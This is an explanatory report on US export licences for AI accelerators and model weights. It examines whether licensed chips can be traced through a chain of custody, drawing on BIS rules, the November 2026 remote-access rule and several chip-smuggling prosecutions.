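# Export licences for AI chips and model weights, and whether the licensed items can be traced

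## What an export licence permits and what a chain of custody must prove

An export licence is a government's permission to send a stated item to a stated recipient abroad for a stated use. Governments have long required one for weapons, nuclear equipment and machine tools with both civil and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has also required one for many exports of AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that are used to train and run AI models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce also put export controls on two new models from the developer Anthropic, and two weeks later it lifted the licence requirement on one of them for a list of approved organisations (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

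The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up a working system. The weights are stored as a file, and even a very large one fits on a few disk drives. An accelerator is a piece of hardware with a serial number. A government that licenses the export of either worries about diversion, the movement of the item to a place, holder or use that the licence does not allow. A chain of custody, an unbroken and checkable record of who held the item, where and when, would show whether diversion had happened. Whether an export licence can provide such a record depends first on what a licence is, which an ordinary shipment illustrates best.

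### One shipment, from application to arrival

Suppose an American server builder sells 64 servers, each holding eight accelerators, to a data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia. A US rule of November 2026 introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because of diversion risk. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with a US-headquartered parent, provided the government receives monthly reports. This operator has a Malaysian parent, so the server builder has to apply for a licence.

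The application goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS defines a role for each party. The server builder is the applicant and, as exporter, will hold the licence. The purchaser is the company abroad that makes the deal, here the operator's parent in Kuala Lumpur. A freight forwarder that takes possession of the crates at the Malaysian airport to pass them on is an intermediate consignee. The Johor operator is the ultimate consignee because it receives the servers, and also the end user because it runs them.

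Firms that rent computing time from the operator do not belong on this list, because they never receive the goods. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes such renting as the usual meaning of "remote access". The November rule regulates it separately, as a use of the chips that can require its own permission.

According to National Law Review, a typical application contains a technical description of the item, with quantities and values; the names, addresses and ownership of the consignees; and a specific explanation of who will use the item and how. BIS may also require supporting documents, some signed by the purchaser or consignee and some issued by a foreign government. At this stage BIS has the exporter's description of the customer, which is based on what the customer told the exporter.

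BIS can test that account. Officials weigh the reliability of each party and any available intelligence under *Part 750*, the chapter of the EAR on processing applications. They can order a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is, and they take it into account if the host government prevents the check. BIS must act on an application within nine days of registering it, usually by approving it, asking for more information or referring it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review it, and a department that gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, excluding time spent on some steps, such as a properly requested pre-licence check. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that poor information-sharing between BIS and the other departments compromises the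 integrity of these reviews.

A BIS licence covers the items, end uses and parties described in the application. For physical goods, it also sets a maximum quantity and value. It generally lasts four years. BIS can revoke it without notice, and a false statement in the application makes it void from the start. The exporter must tell the other parties in writing which conditions bind them.

All of this concerns a transaction that has not happened yet. The server builder could leave the licence in a drawer and never ship anything, and the document would read exactly the same. (Part 750 allows for this: exporters must keep unused licences too.)

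The first record of an actual movement is made at departure, when the exporter or its agent must file an electronic statement under BIS's *Part 758*, the chapter on export clearance. The statement gives the parties' names and addresses, the description, quantity and value of the goods, and the licence number. BIS, US customs and the Census Bureau can all see it. For servers of this class, the filing must also label them as advanced computing items. It doesn't normally include serial numbers, which Part 758 requires only for temporary exports of certain firearms or when a licence condition requires them.

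From here, several companies hold information about the shipment. The commercial invoice must carry a warning that nobody may resell or transfer the goods without US approval. The airline has an air waybill, which must limit delivery to the countries of the parties on the licence. If the plane has to unload in another country, and exporting the goods there would also require a licence, the carrier must inform both the exporter and BIS. The exporter then has ten days from the unloading to report it and propose what to do. BIS's enforcement officers can inspect the crates at any point or order the carrier to bring them back.

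When the crates reach Johor, the operator's warehouse staff count them and write a receiving report. That report and the inventory logs that follow are the best evidence that the servers arrived, and they belong to the operator. Neither Part 750 nor Part 758 requires anyone to tell BIS that delivery took place, unless a licence condition calls for a report. BIS can demand these records, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, could not establish how systematically it does so.

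### After delivery

The legal duties continue after delivery, a principle US agencies sum up as "the law follows the goods". If the operator wants to sell the servers to another Malaysian firm or send them to a third country, it needs permission again. The November rule can also require permission for a change in how a data centre uses chips it already has.

Later shipments can leave fewer records than the first export. A reseller who ignores the duty to apply for a licence creates no application. Even a lawful onward shipment leaves fewer records, because BIS tells re-exporters and firms exporting from abroad to skip the steps on the electronic export filing. Part 750 also allows some changes without notice to BIS. The exporter may, in most cases, replace one Malaysian freight forwarder with another, and the ultimate consignee may change its address to anywhere else in Malaysia.

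BIS therefore holds a running total of what exporters shipped to whom. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this differs from a list of what is now on site, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. A special authorisation for approved data centres did require such logs, along with reports every six months, but the November 2026 rule abolished it. The same rule requires monthly reports for US-owned recipients, covering the product name, computing power, quantity, parties and date of each transaction. National Law Review's list of the reports' contents does not include serial numbers.

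If a reseller diverts chips, Nvidia or the server builder is liable only if it had "knowledge" that the diversion was intended, although that standard includes a duty to ask questions when a deal looks suspicious. The reseller is liable under US law, but enforcing that against a company abroad may require extradition, or access to company records that its government has to allow.

### What a chain of custody has to prove

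The term "chain of custody" comes from the handling of evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *chain of custody* describes a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each transfer, and the reason for the transfer. Under a 2025 forensic standard, reproduced in NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, the record runs from collection to the item's final return or disposal. The paperwork for the Johor shipment covers only the early part of the servers' life.

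Commercial supply chains use a looser definition of chain of custody. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2020), the international standard, defines the term as the process by which goods and the information about them are "transferred, monitored and controlled" at each step. It covers schemes that keep every batch separate and schemes that let certified and uncertified material mix. Totals that balance may be good enough for timber or palm oil, but they are much less useful to a government that wants to know whether particular chips have gone to China.

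For an export licence to carry a chain of custody in the strict sense, five conditions have to hold:

1. The item can be identified. Someone standing in front of it can match it to one entry in the record, and not merely to a description that fits thousands of others.
2. The item can be in only one place at a time. Proof that a chip is in Johor is then also proof that it is not in Shenzhen.
3. Someone who can be held to account records every handover, including the ones between foreign companies years after the export.
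4. The receiving side checks the licence. An authority in the importing state compares the goods with the permission, and can refuse them.
5. A break in the chain gets noticed, and soon enough for somebody to act on it.

The forensic definitions cover only the record of handovers. They can leave the first two conditions unstated because a knife in a labelled bag is one object and stays one object. The last two conditions matter more in trade than in a police store, because the people who keep the police record generally want it to be reliable, while a buyer of restricted chips may have worked to evade the record.

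### Custody, provenance and authenticity

Custody is easy to confuse with provenance and authenticity. Custody concerns who holds an item now and who held it before. Provenance concerns where the item came from. NIST's definition of *provenance* also covers ownership, location and later changes, so it overlaps with custody, but for licensing it helps to use the word only for origin. Authenticity concerns whether the item is what it purports to be. NIST's definition of *authenticity* includes being genuine and verifiable, and the Society of American Archivists' entry adds freedom from tampering.

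An item can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. A working H100 on a market stall in Shenzhen may be authentic, and its provenance is known because Nvidia designed it, but its custody since then is unknown. The opposite case appears in a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone. An inspector who only compared stickers with the inventory would have found nothing wrong with the custody record, even though the servers were fakes. A chain of custody for chips therefore needs a test of authenticity, at least wherever someone checks the goods against the record.

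### A crate of chips and a file

The crate bound for Johor largely meets the physical conditions. Each accelerator has a serial number, and advanced ones also contain a unique cryptographic key that can prove their identity, although the licence and the export filing normally record only the number of units. A chip cannot be in two places at once. The exporter, the airline, the forwarder and the operator hold records of the handovers, but nobody is obliged to combine them. Avellar and Grunewald judge that it is not feasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip once chips enter the worldwide network of small resellers.

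The check on the receiving side is mostly absent. BIS provides something like it only for Hong Kong. When a licence names an intermediate consignee there, BIS issues a duplicate for submission to the Hong Kong Trade Department. Part 750 has no such arrangement for Malaysia. A carrier that discovers a violation while it has the shipment must report it at once. After delivery, someone has to inspect the site in person to notice a break in the chain of custody, ideally with a list of the items that should be there.

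Now suppose that the American company sends the Johor operator a file of model weights. A short code computed from the file's contents can identify an exact copy, but sending the file creates a second copy and leaves the original in place. The maximum quantity that BIS writes into licences for goods does not apply to software and technology. BIS requires no export filing for electronic exports, and the warning on the invoice is compulsory only for tangible shipments. Malaysian customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect, and if a thief copies the file, nothing goes missing. However, a company that holds valuable weights can log every access to them in more detail than a freight forwarder would record, and a licence could require those logs.

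The most advanced American models typically stay on servers in the United States, and customers abroad use them over a network. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". ISO's chain-of-custody standard applies to materials and products and excludes services as final outputs.

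## Deciding which chip shipments need a licence

The server builder in the Johor example needed a licence because it was shipping advanced chips to Malaysia and its customer had no American parent. Under the US rules as of December 2026, an exporter has to establish four things: how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the customer, and what the data centre will do with it. If the chip is powerful enough, the destination, ownership or use can each create a licence requirement. The exporter can find the chip's performance on a data sheet, but only the data centre's customer records show who is renting time on it.

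BIS built up these tests over four years. In October 2022 it restricted chips and supercomputer items that China could use to modernise its military. A year later it revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), that revision replaced a test of how fast chips exchange data with one of performance density (computing power relative to chip area), and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop China buying through third parties. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and covered some model weights. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS began to rescind it and announced that it would not enforce it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS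 Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it with an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors".

### What the chip is

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, the exporter takes the manufacturer's figure for the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and doubles it, because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. The exporter then multiplies the result by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the bit length doubles but the chip runs at half the speed, so the TPP is the same.

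Chips above set levels of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density fall under control category 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. A foreign-made chip subject to the US rules remains subject to them when it is built into a foreign server, as National Law Review explains.

A Chinese company might also design its own chip and have a foundry outside China make it. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips from foundries are controlled data-centre chips, and the November rule leaves foundries fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule also requires a licence to ship a controlled chip from a foundry to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the chip's designer. This requirement affects friendly countries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without a specific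 approval face immediate disruption.

### Where it is going

Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule added five more, including Malaysia, bringing the total to about 45. BIS decides applications for these five case by case, considering how well each country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS on enforcement. It can add more countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS has also said that it may respond with measures such as import restrictions if governments tolerate evasion.

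Exporters shipping to the exempt American-owned recipients in these five countries must file monthly reports by the first business day of the following month. The reports must include the product details, the parties' ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users. The exemption covers only the licence requirement based on destination, so the new controls on use still apply to an American-owned data centre that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

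The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Most other shipments to the country need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve them.

### Who owns the recipient

A shipment anywhere in the world needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. These recipients are called "covered companies" below. If the Johor operator belonged to a Shanghai group, BIS would presume that it should refuse the application, even though the servers would stay in Malaysia.

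BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least half the shares. It suspended this Affiliates Rule less than two months later, during trade talks with China, so for now a listed company's subsidiaries do not automatically face the same restrictions. The suspension was to run until 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). A further notice, listed among the related documents in PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), extends it to 10 January 2027.

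### What the data centre will do with it

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. A second article in National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The November rule's main response is a new section of the regulations, 744.24, which requires a licence if the exporter knows the chips are going to any data centre outside the United States that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to covered companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips in a group.

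Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide a Chinese company with 757 H100s and remain under the limit, and the 758th takes it over. For other hardware, National Law Review gives these approximate figures:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
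| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The 64 servers bound for Johor hold 512 chips, which come to about 8.1 million TPP if they are H100s and about 18.4 million if they are B200s. The H100s would be under the limit even if one Chinese company rented all of them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but that allowance applied to shipments, while the new limit applies to the computing power that covered companies can use. A very large data centre with a few small Chinese customers may therefore never reach the new limit.

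An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a physical or digital connection. If the Johor operator pooled its 64 H100 servers with 31 more in Indonesia and offered them all to one Chinese customer, it would be providing 760 chips, just over the limit. The limit also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean firm rented the chips to train a model for a company in China, an exporter with reason to know this would have to treat the computing power as going to China.

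Staying below 12 million TPP does not rule out a licence requirement, because BIS also relies on section 744.23, a 2023 provision that requires a licence for exports "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now interprets those words to include a Chinese company that buys the chips for use elsewhere, or that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. If the 64 Johor servers held H100s, a Chinese customer renting 33 of them would use only about 4.2 million TPP, but the export would need a licence because that is more than half of the data centre's computing power.

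Section 744.24 has two notable gaps. It exempts data centres that provide computing power to covered companies only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the party relying on the exemption reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. The section also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. Section 744.24 therefore does not apply if a Chinese company rents 758 H100s in Virginia.

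### Presumed knowledge

The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on what the exporter knows, and BIS has tried to stop exporters from avoiding it by asking nothing. "Knowledge" in its regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects the exporter to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

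This discourages refusals to answer but does less to prevent false answers. The server builder cannot see the operator's network or who logs in to it. It receives a description of the operator's customer screening, which relies partly on what customers disclose about their owners. A shell company with plausible papers could get past both the operator's screening and the server builder's check.

### A change of use after delivery

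Suppose the Johor operator receives its servers lawfully, rents them to Malaysian banks for two years and then signs a large Chinese customer. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", the same legal category as handing goods to a new owner within Malaysia. If the contract takes the operator over the limit, the operator needs permission. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that played no part in importing them.

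A seller that ships without a licence must now warn the recipient about this requirement and keep a record of the warning. Later sellers must do the same, so in principle every new holder of the chips receives the warning.

Tracing is considerably harder when the violation is a change in who uses the chips or how heavily they use them. Even a perfect custody record would look the same before and after, because the chips stay in the same building with the same owner. Detecting the change requires usage records, which only the operator is likely to have.

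Data centres that were already serving covered companies on this scale must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports to them. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. Legal 500 lists as another open question what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence when the period ends. This could easily happen, because BIS may take 90 days or more to decide.

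### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out computing time looks more like a service. BIS previously advised, in guidance WilmerHale quotes, that a company selling computing capacity falls outside the regulations because it sends the user no commodity, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding BIS's powers to cover access through the cloud. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and WilmerHale reads this statement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

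The argument for the rule is that BIS still requires a licence for a physical item and treats the rental as that item's end use. This argument is strongest before the sale. BIS has long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them, and a server builder that knows it is supplying a Chinese company's rented cluster is clearly exporting something. The argument is weaker against an operator that already owns the chips and takes on a customer, because the only new event is the service, which BIS said it did not regulate. A court could uphold the rule for exporters and reject it for existing data centres, which would remove much of the duty that continues after delivery.

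In the preamble to the November rule, BIS maintains that "for an entity" in the 2023 provision has always covered a data centre's main remote user, and it advises companies in violation to disclose this voluntarily. A separate objection to this reading is that it means companies that relied on the earlier guidance may have been breaking the law for three years.

### H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was licensing direct chip sales to Chinese companies while it tightened the rules for renting chips to them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee (Pillsbury, 2026). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) put this into effect in January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, but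 it now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X only just qualifies, and the B200 is far too powerful to qualify.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US customers. The total computing power of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.

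The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the ultimate consignee's physical security and customer screening, and list any intended remote users from seven countries, including China. The consignee may not transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS says it will routinely verify relevant parts of these certifications, using methods it considers appropriate.

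An independent American laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The test would show whether a chip is more powerful than the licence allows. BIS does not require the laboratory to record the identity of the chips, so the results are of little use for recognising them later in China.

*US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported in May 2026 that about ten firms had been approved to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published much fuller figures on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, and *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (Outlook India, 2026) reports them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to send 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000.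 Tencent was approved for 150,000, twice the reported limit per customer, and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, as are Baidu and BYD, which also received approvals.

Even if all 879,000 were H200s, the less powerful of the two chips, they would be more than 1,100 times the quantity that triggers a licence under section 744.24. This is not quite a contradiction, because the section requires permission for the rental but does not ban it. In both cases the US government reserves the right to choose which Chinese companies get the computing power, so much depends on how well it checks them.

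Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Beijing had been slow to let its companies buy. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in response to the committee's figures that the approvals carried "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Commerce replied that its licensing follows the January rule, which it described as adding significant national security requirements.

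The New York Times tested the vetting by visiting the addresses of two companies that Commerce had approved to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. The Business Times reprinted the report as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). One company, New Matrix, was about 17 months old. Its listed office in a Beijing industrial park was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the park's managers had no record of the company. When Commerce approved it, its registered address was a compound where thousands of other companies were also registered on paper. Corporate records connect its owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. The other company, Maginfra, had a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Analysts told the Times they believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List. Maginfra did not respond to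 the newspaper's questions.

An empty office does not prove diversion, since a new company may have its workshop somewhere else. But the January rule barely covers assemblers, even though they take physical possession of the chips. BIS requires descriptions of physical security and customer screening only for the ultimate consignee, the party that receives the finished servers. The exporter must confirm that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List, but New Matrix and Maginfra could have close ties to a listed company without being listed themselves. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would restrict them automatically only if listed organisations held at least half of their shares.

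## Tying a licence to particular chips, and how smugglers broke the link

If a licence gives only a quantity, an inspector who finds H200s in a Chinese data centre cannot use it to tell whether they are the ones approved for New Matrix. The inspector has to match them using other documents, and private companies hold most of those.

### From the licence to the rack

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could trace a random sample of chips through these documents. The auditor first compares the licence with the purchase order, the invoice, the end-use statement and the electronic export filing, looking for differences in the parties, quantities or destination. The auditor then uses the carrier's papers and the warehouse's records to check whether the goods moved as declared, and finally checks the data centre's inventory.

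| Record | What connects it to the licence | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Export filing | Licence number | Exporter and US government |
| Commercial invoice | Parties, product, quantity and value | Seller and buyer |
| Air waybill, or bill of lading for sea freight | Parties and description of the cargo | Carrier and exporter |
| Warehouse receipt | Quantity and date of arrival | Recipient |
| Rack inventory | Serial numbers, if the auditor can match them to the sale | Data centre |

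The export filing is easy to match to the licence because it contains the licence number and the government's system issues a receipt number when it accepts the filing. For the records further down the table, the auditor mostly matches names and quantities. If the Johor operator sold its 64 new servers and replaced them with 64 older ones of the same model, the papers from the licence to the warehouse receipt would still agree. The rack inventory would reveal the swap only if the auditor also had the seller's list of serial numbers.

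Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of this reading on a platform run by BIS. That would make honest mistakes and clumsy frauds easier to find, but it would do little to catch forged papers that agree with one another. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

### A server sold through resellers

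The Johor operator bought directly from the server builder, but many sales pass through more companies. Nvidia supplies server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and HPE. The builders sell some of their machines to distributors, only a few of which are large, and the distributors sell mainly to resellers.

Suppose a server goes from a builder in California to an American distributor, then to a reseller in Singapore, and then to a data centre in Johor. The first sale happens inside the United States and leaves records with two American companies. The second is the export, which has normally needed a licence since November 2026, and the distributor has to file the electronic statement for it. This filing is the last record that the US government routinely receives. The reseller makes no US export filing when it sends the server to Johor. Its invoice stays in Singapore and the data centre's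 receipt stays in Malaysia, so BIS can see them only if those companies hand them over or their governments help.

Responsibility for a later diversion is also harder to enforce beyond this point. The knowledge standard applies to the American sellers. BIS treats an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs as a warning sign, and sellers cannot protect themselves by telling sales staff to discourage talk about the end use. BIS can impose civil penalties on the foreign reseller without waiting for a criminal case, but it can't collect the money from a company that no longer exists. Grunewald, interviewed in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that a shell company or distributor usually imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. He says these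 shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Once the chips are in China, local vendors are free to sell them. GZERO Media reports that, according to public records, Chinese universities and research institutes acquired restricted Nvidia chips as recently as November 2026.

### Labels, registries and keys inside the chip

An inspector on site can try to identify a server in three ways. Reading the printed label is the quickest and costs almost nothing, but it proves only that somebody attached the label to that machine. A smuggler can print a copy or peel off the genuine one.

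A serial number is more useful if a central registry records who should have the chip that bears it. An inspector could then spot a number that two data centres had both reported, or one that turned up in a city where no licence allowed the chip. But the inspector would still have to trust that the number belonged to the chip, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler can take the identifier off one chip and fix it to another.

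Attestation avoids this problem with a secret key stored inside the chip. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip combines it with the secret key to produce a signature, which it sends back. The computer checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to forge one. The random number is new each time, so replaying an earlier signature fails. A replica with a perfect label also fails because it lacks the secret key needed to produce a valid signature.

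Attestation proves that the chip with a particular key answered a moment ago. It doesn't prove who owns the chip or that the chip is in the room. An operator could secretly pass the inspector's question to a chip in Shenzhen and return its answer, so the inspector would have to connect directly to the server or time the reply. The chip also has to be running, so attestation can't check chips in transit.

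Attestation is fairly cheap because advanced chips already contain the key. Most of the cost is the labour of powering up the machines and querying them. Avellar and Grunewald propose reading serial numbers first and using attestation to confirm them.

BIS would have to create the registry. Avellar and Grunewald describe one that holds serial numbers and ownership records, and ideally covers re-exports as well as exports from the United States. To support a licence, each chip's entry would also need to include its public key, the server that contains it, the licence or exemption that covered its export, its current location, and the date and parties of every transfer. The entry should identify the server because invoices often count servers, and a smuggler can take the chips out and sell them separately.

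The registry would also have to account for broken chips, because otherwise operators could claim that any missing chips had failed and been thrown away. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, two or three of the 512 chips in Johor would fail each year, and an operator that reported 50 failures would need to explain why.

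American exporters could fill in the first registry entry for every chip. Later entries would depend on foreign owners reporting their sales, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would cooperate. Even a registry with gaps could still help investigators. According to Transformer, vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s. Someone who bought one could query its key and look up the last registered holder, whom investigators could question first.

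### Relabelled chips from Texas

The first American conviction for diverting AI chips involved almost none of the paperwork described above. Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a Houston-area company called Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and Hong Kong between October 2024 and May 2025. A court unsealed records of the case in December 2025. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Since both companies were American, the sale needed no export licence and left no export filing.

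At the next step, shipping documents falsely described the goods as items such as adapter cards. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that, according to prosecutors, warehouses in the network replaced the Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Prosecutors also accused two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Hsu's guilty plea does not settle the case against them.

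The first of the five conditions, that someone can match the item to its record, failed before the chips left the country. Attestation would have exposed the false Sandkyan label, but only if an officer had been suspicious enough to unpack a chip described as an adapter card and power it up. Hao Global's finances were a better warning sign. Prosecutors called it a shell company with virtually no assets, and it received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company. A supplier that asked where the money came from might have stopped the sale.

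Investigators noticed the scheme while it was running. They seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and say they kept about $100 million more from going overseas, so the $160 million figure does not reliably show how much reached China.

A newer case also involves an unusual source of payment. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, on three charges. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the indictment. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege Lui and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, named acceptable end users in false documents, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies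 paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. That should make a seller suspicious, because shippers normally charge to move servers and don't pay for the servers themselves. These are still allegations. If they are true, the record failed at the handover in Southeast Asia, where nobody accountable recorded the onward shipment.

### Replica servers in a warehouse

The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user.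 Many allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's premises in Taiwan and then to the buyer, before a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and that the timing was deliberate. The AI Diffusion Rule was about to introduce licences for Southeast Asia, and Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes a message that Liaw allegedly sent to the buyer: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Until then, the shipments to Southeast Asia needed no licence, so BIS had no application in which to examine the buyer. Shipping to China did require a licence, which the smugglers never had.

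Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space.

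For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been. Some of the replicas were ready for reuse that December, when the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them between boxes and replicas.

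The smugglers put replicas in the warehouse to hide the absence of the original servers. Two conditions failed, because the record of handovers stopped at the Southeast Asian buyer and the identification of the goods relied on stickers. Attestation would have exposed any replica the inspectors tried to switch on. Servers had been leaving for China for months before anyone opened the boxes and discovered the break.

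Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang was still a fugitive at the time of Sun's plea. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November. The claims about Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

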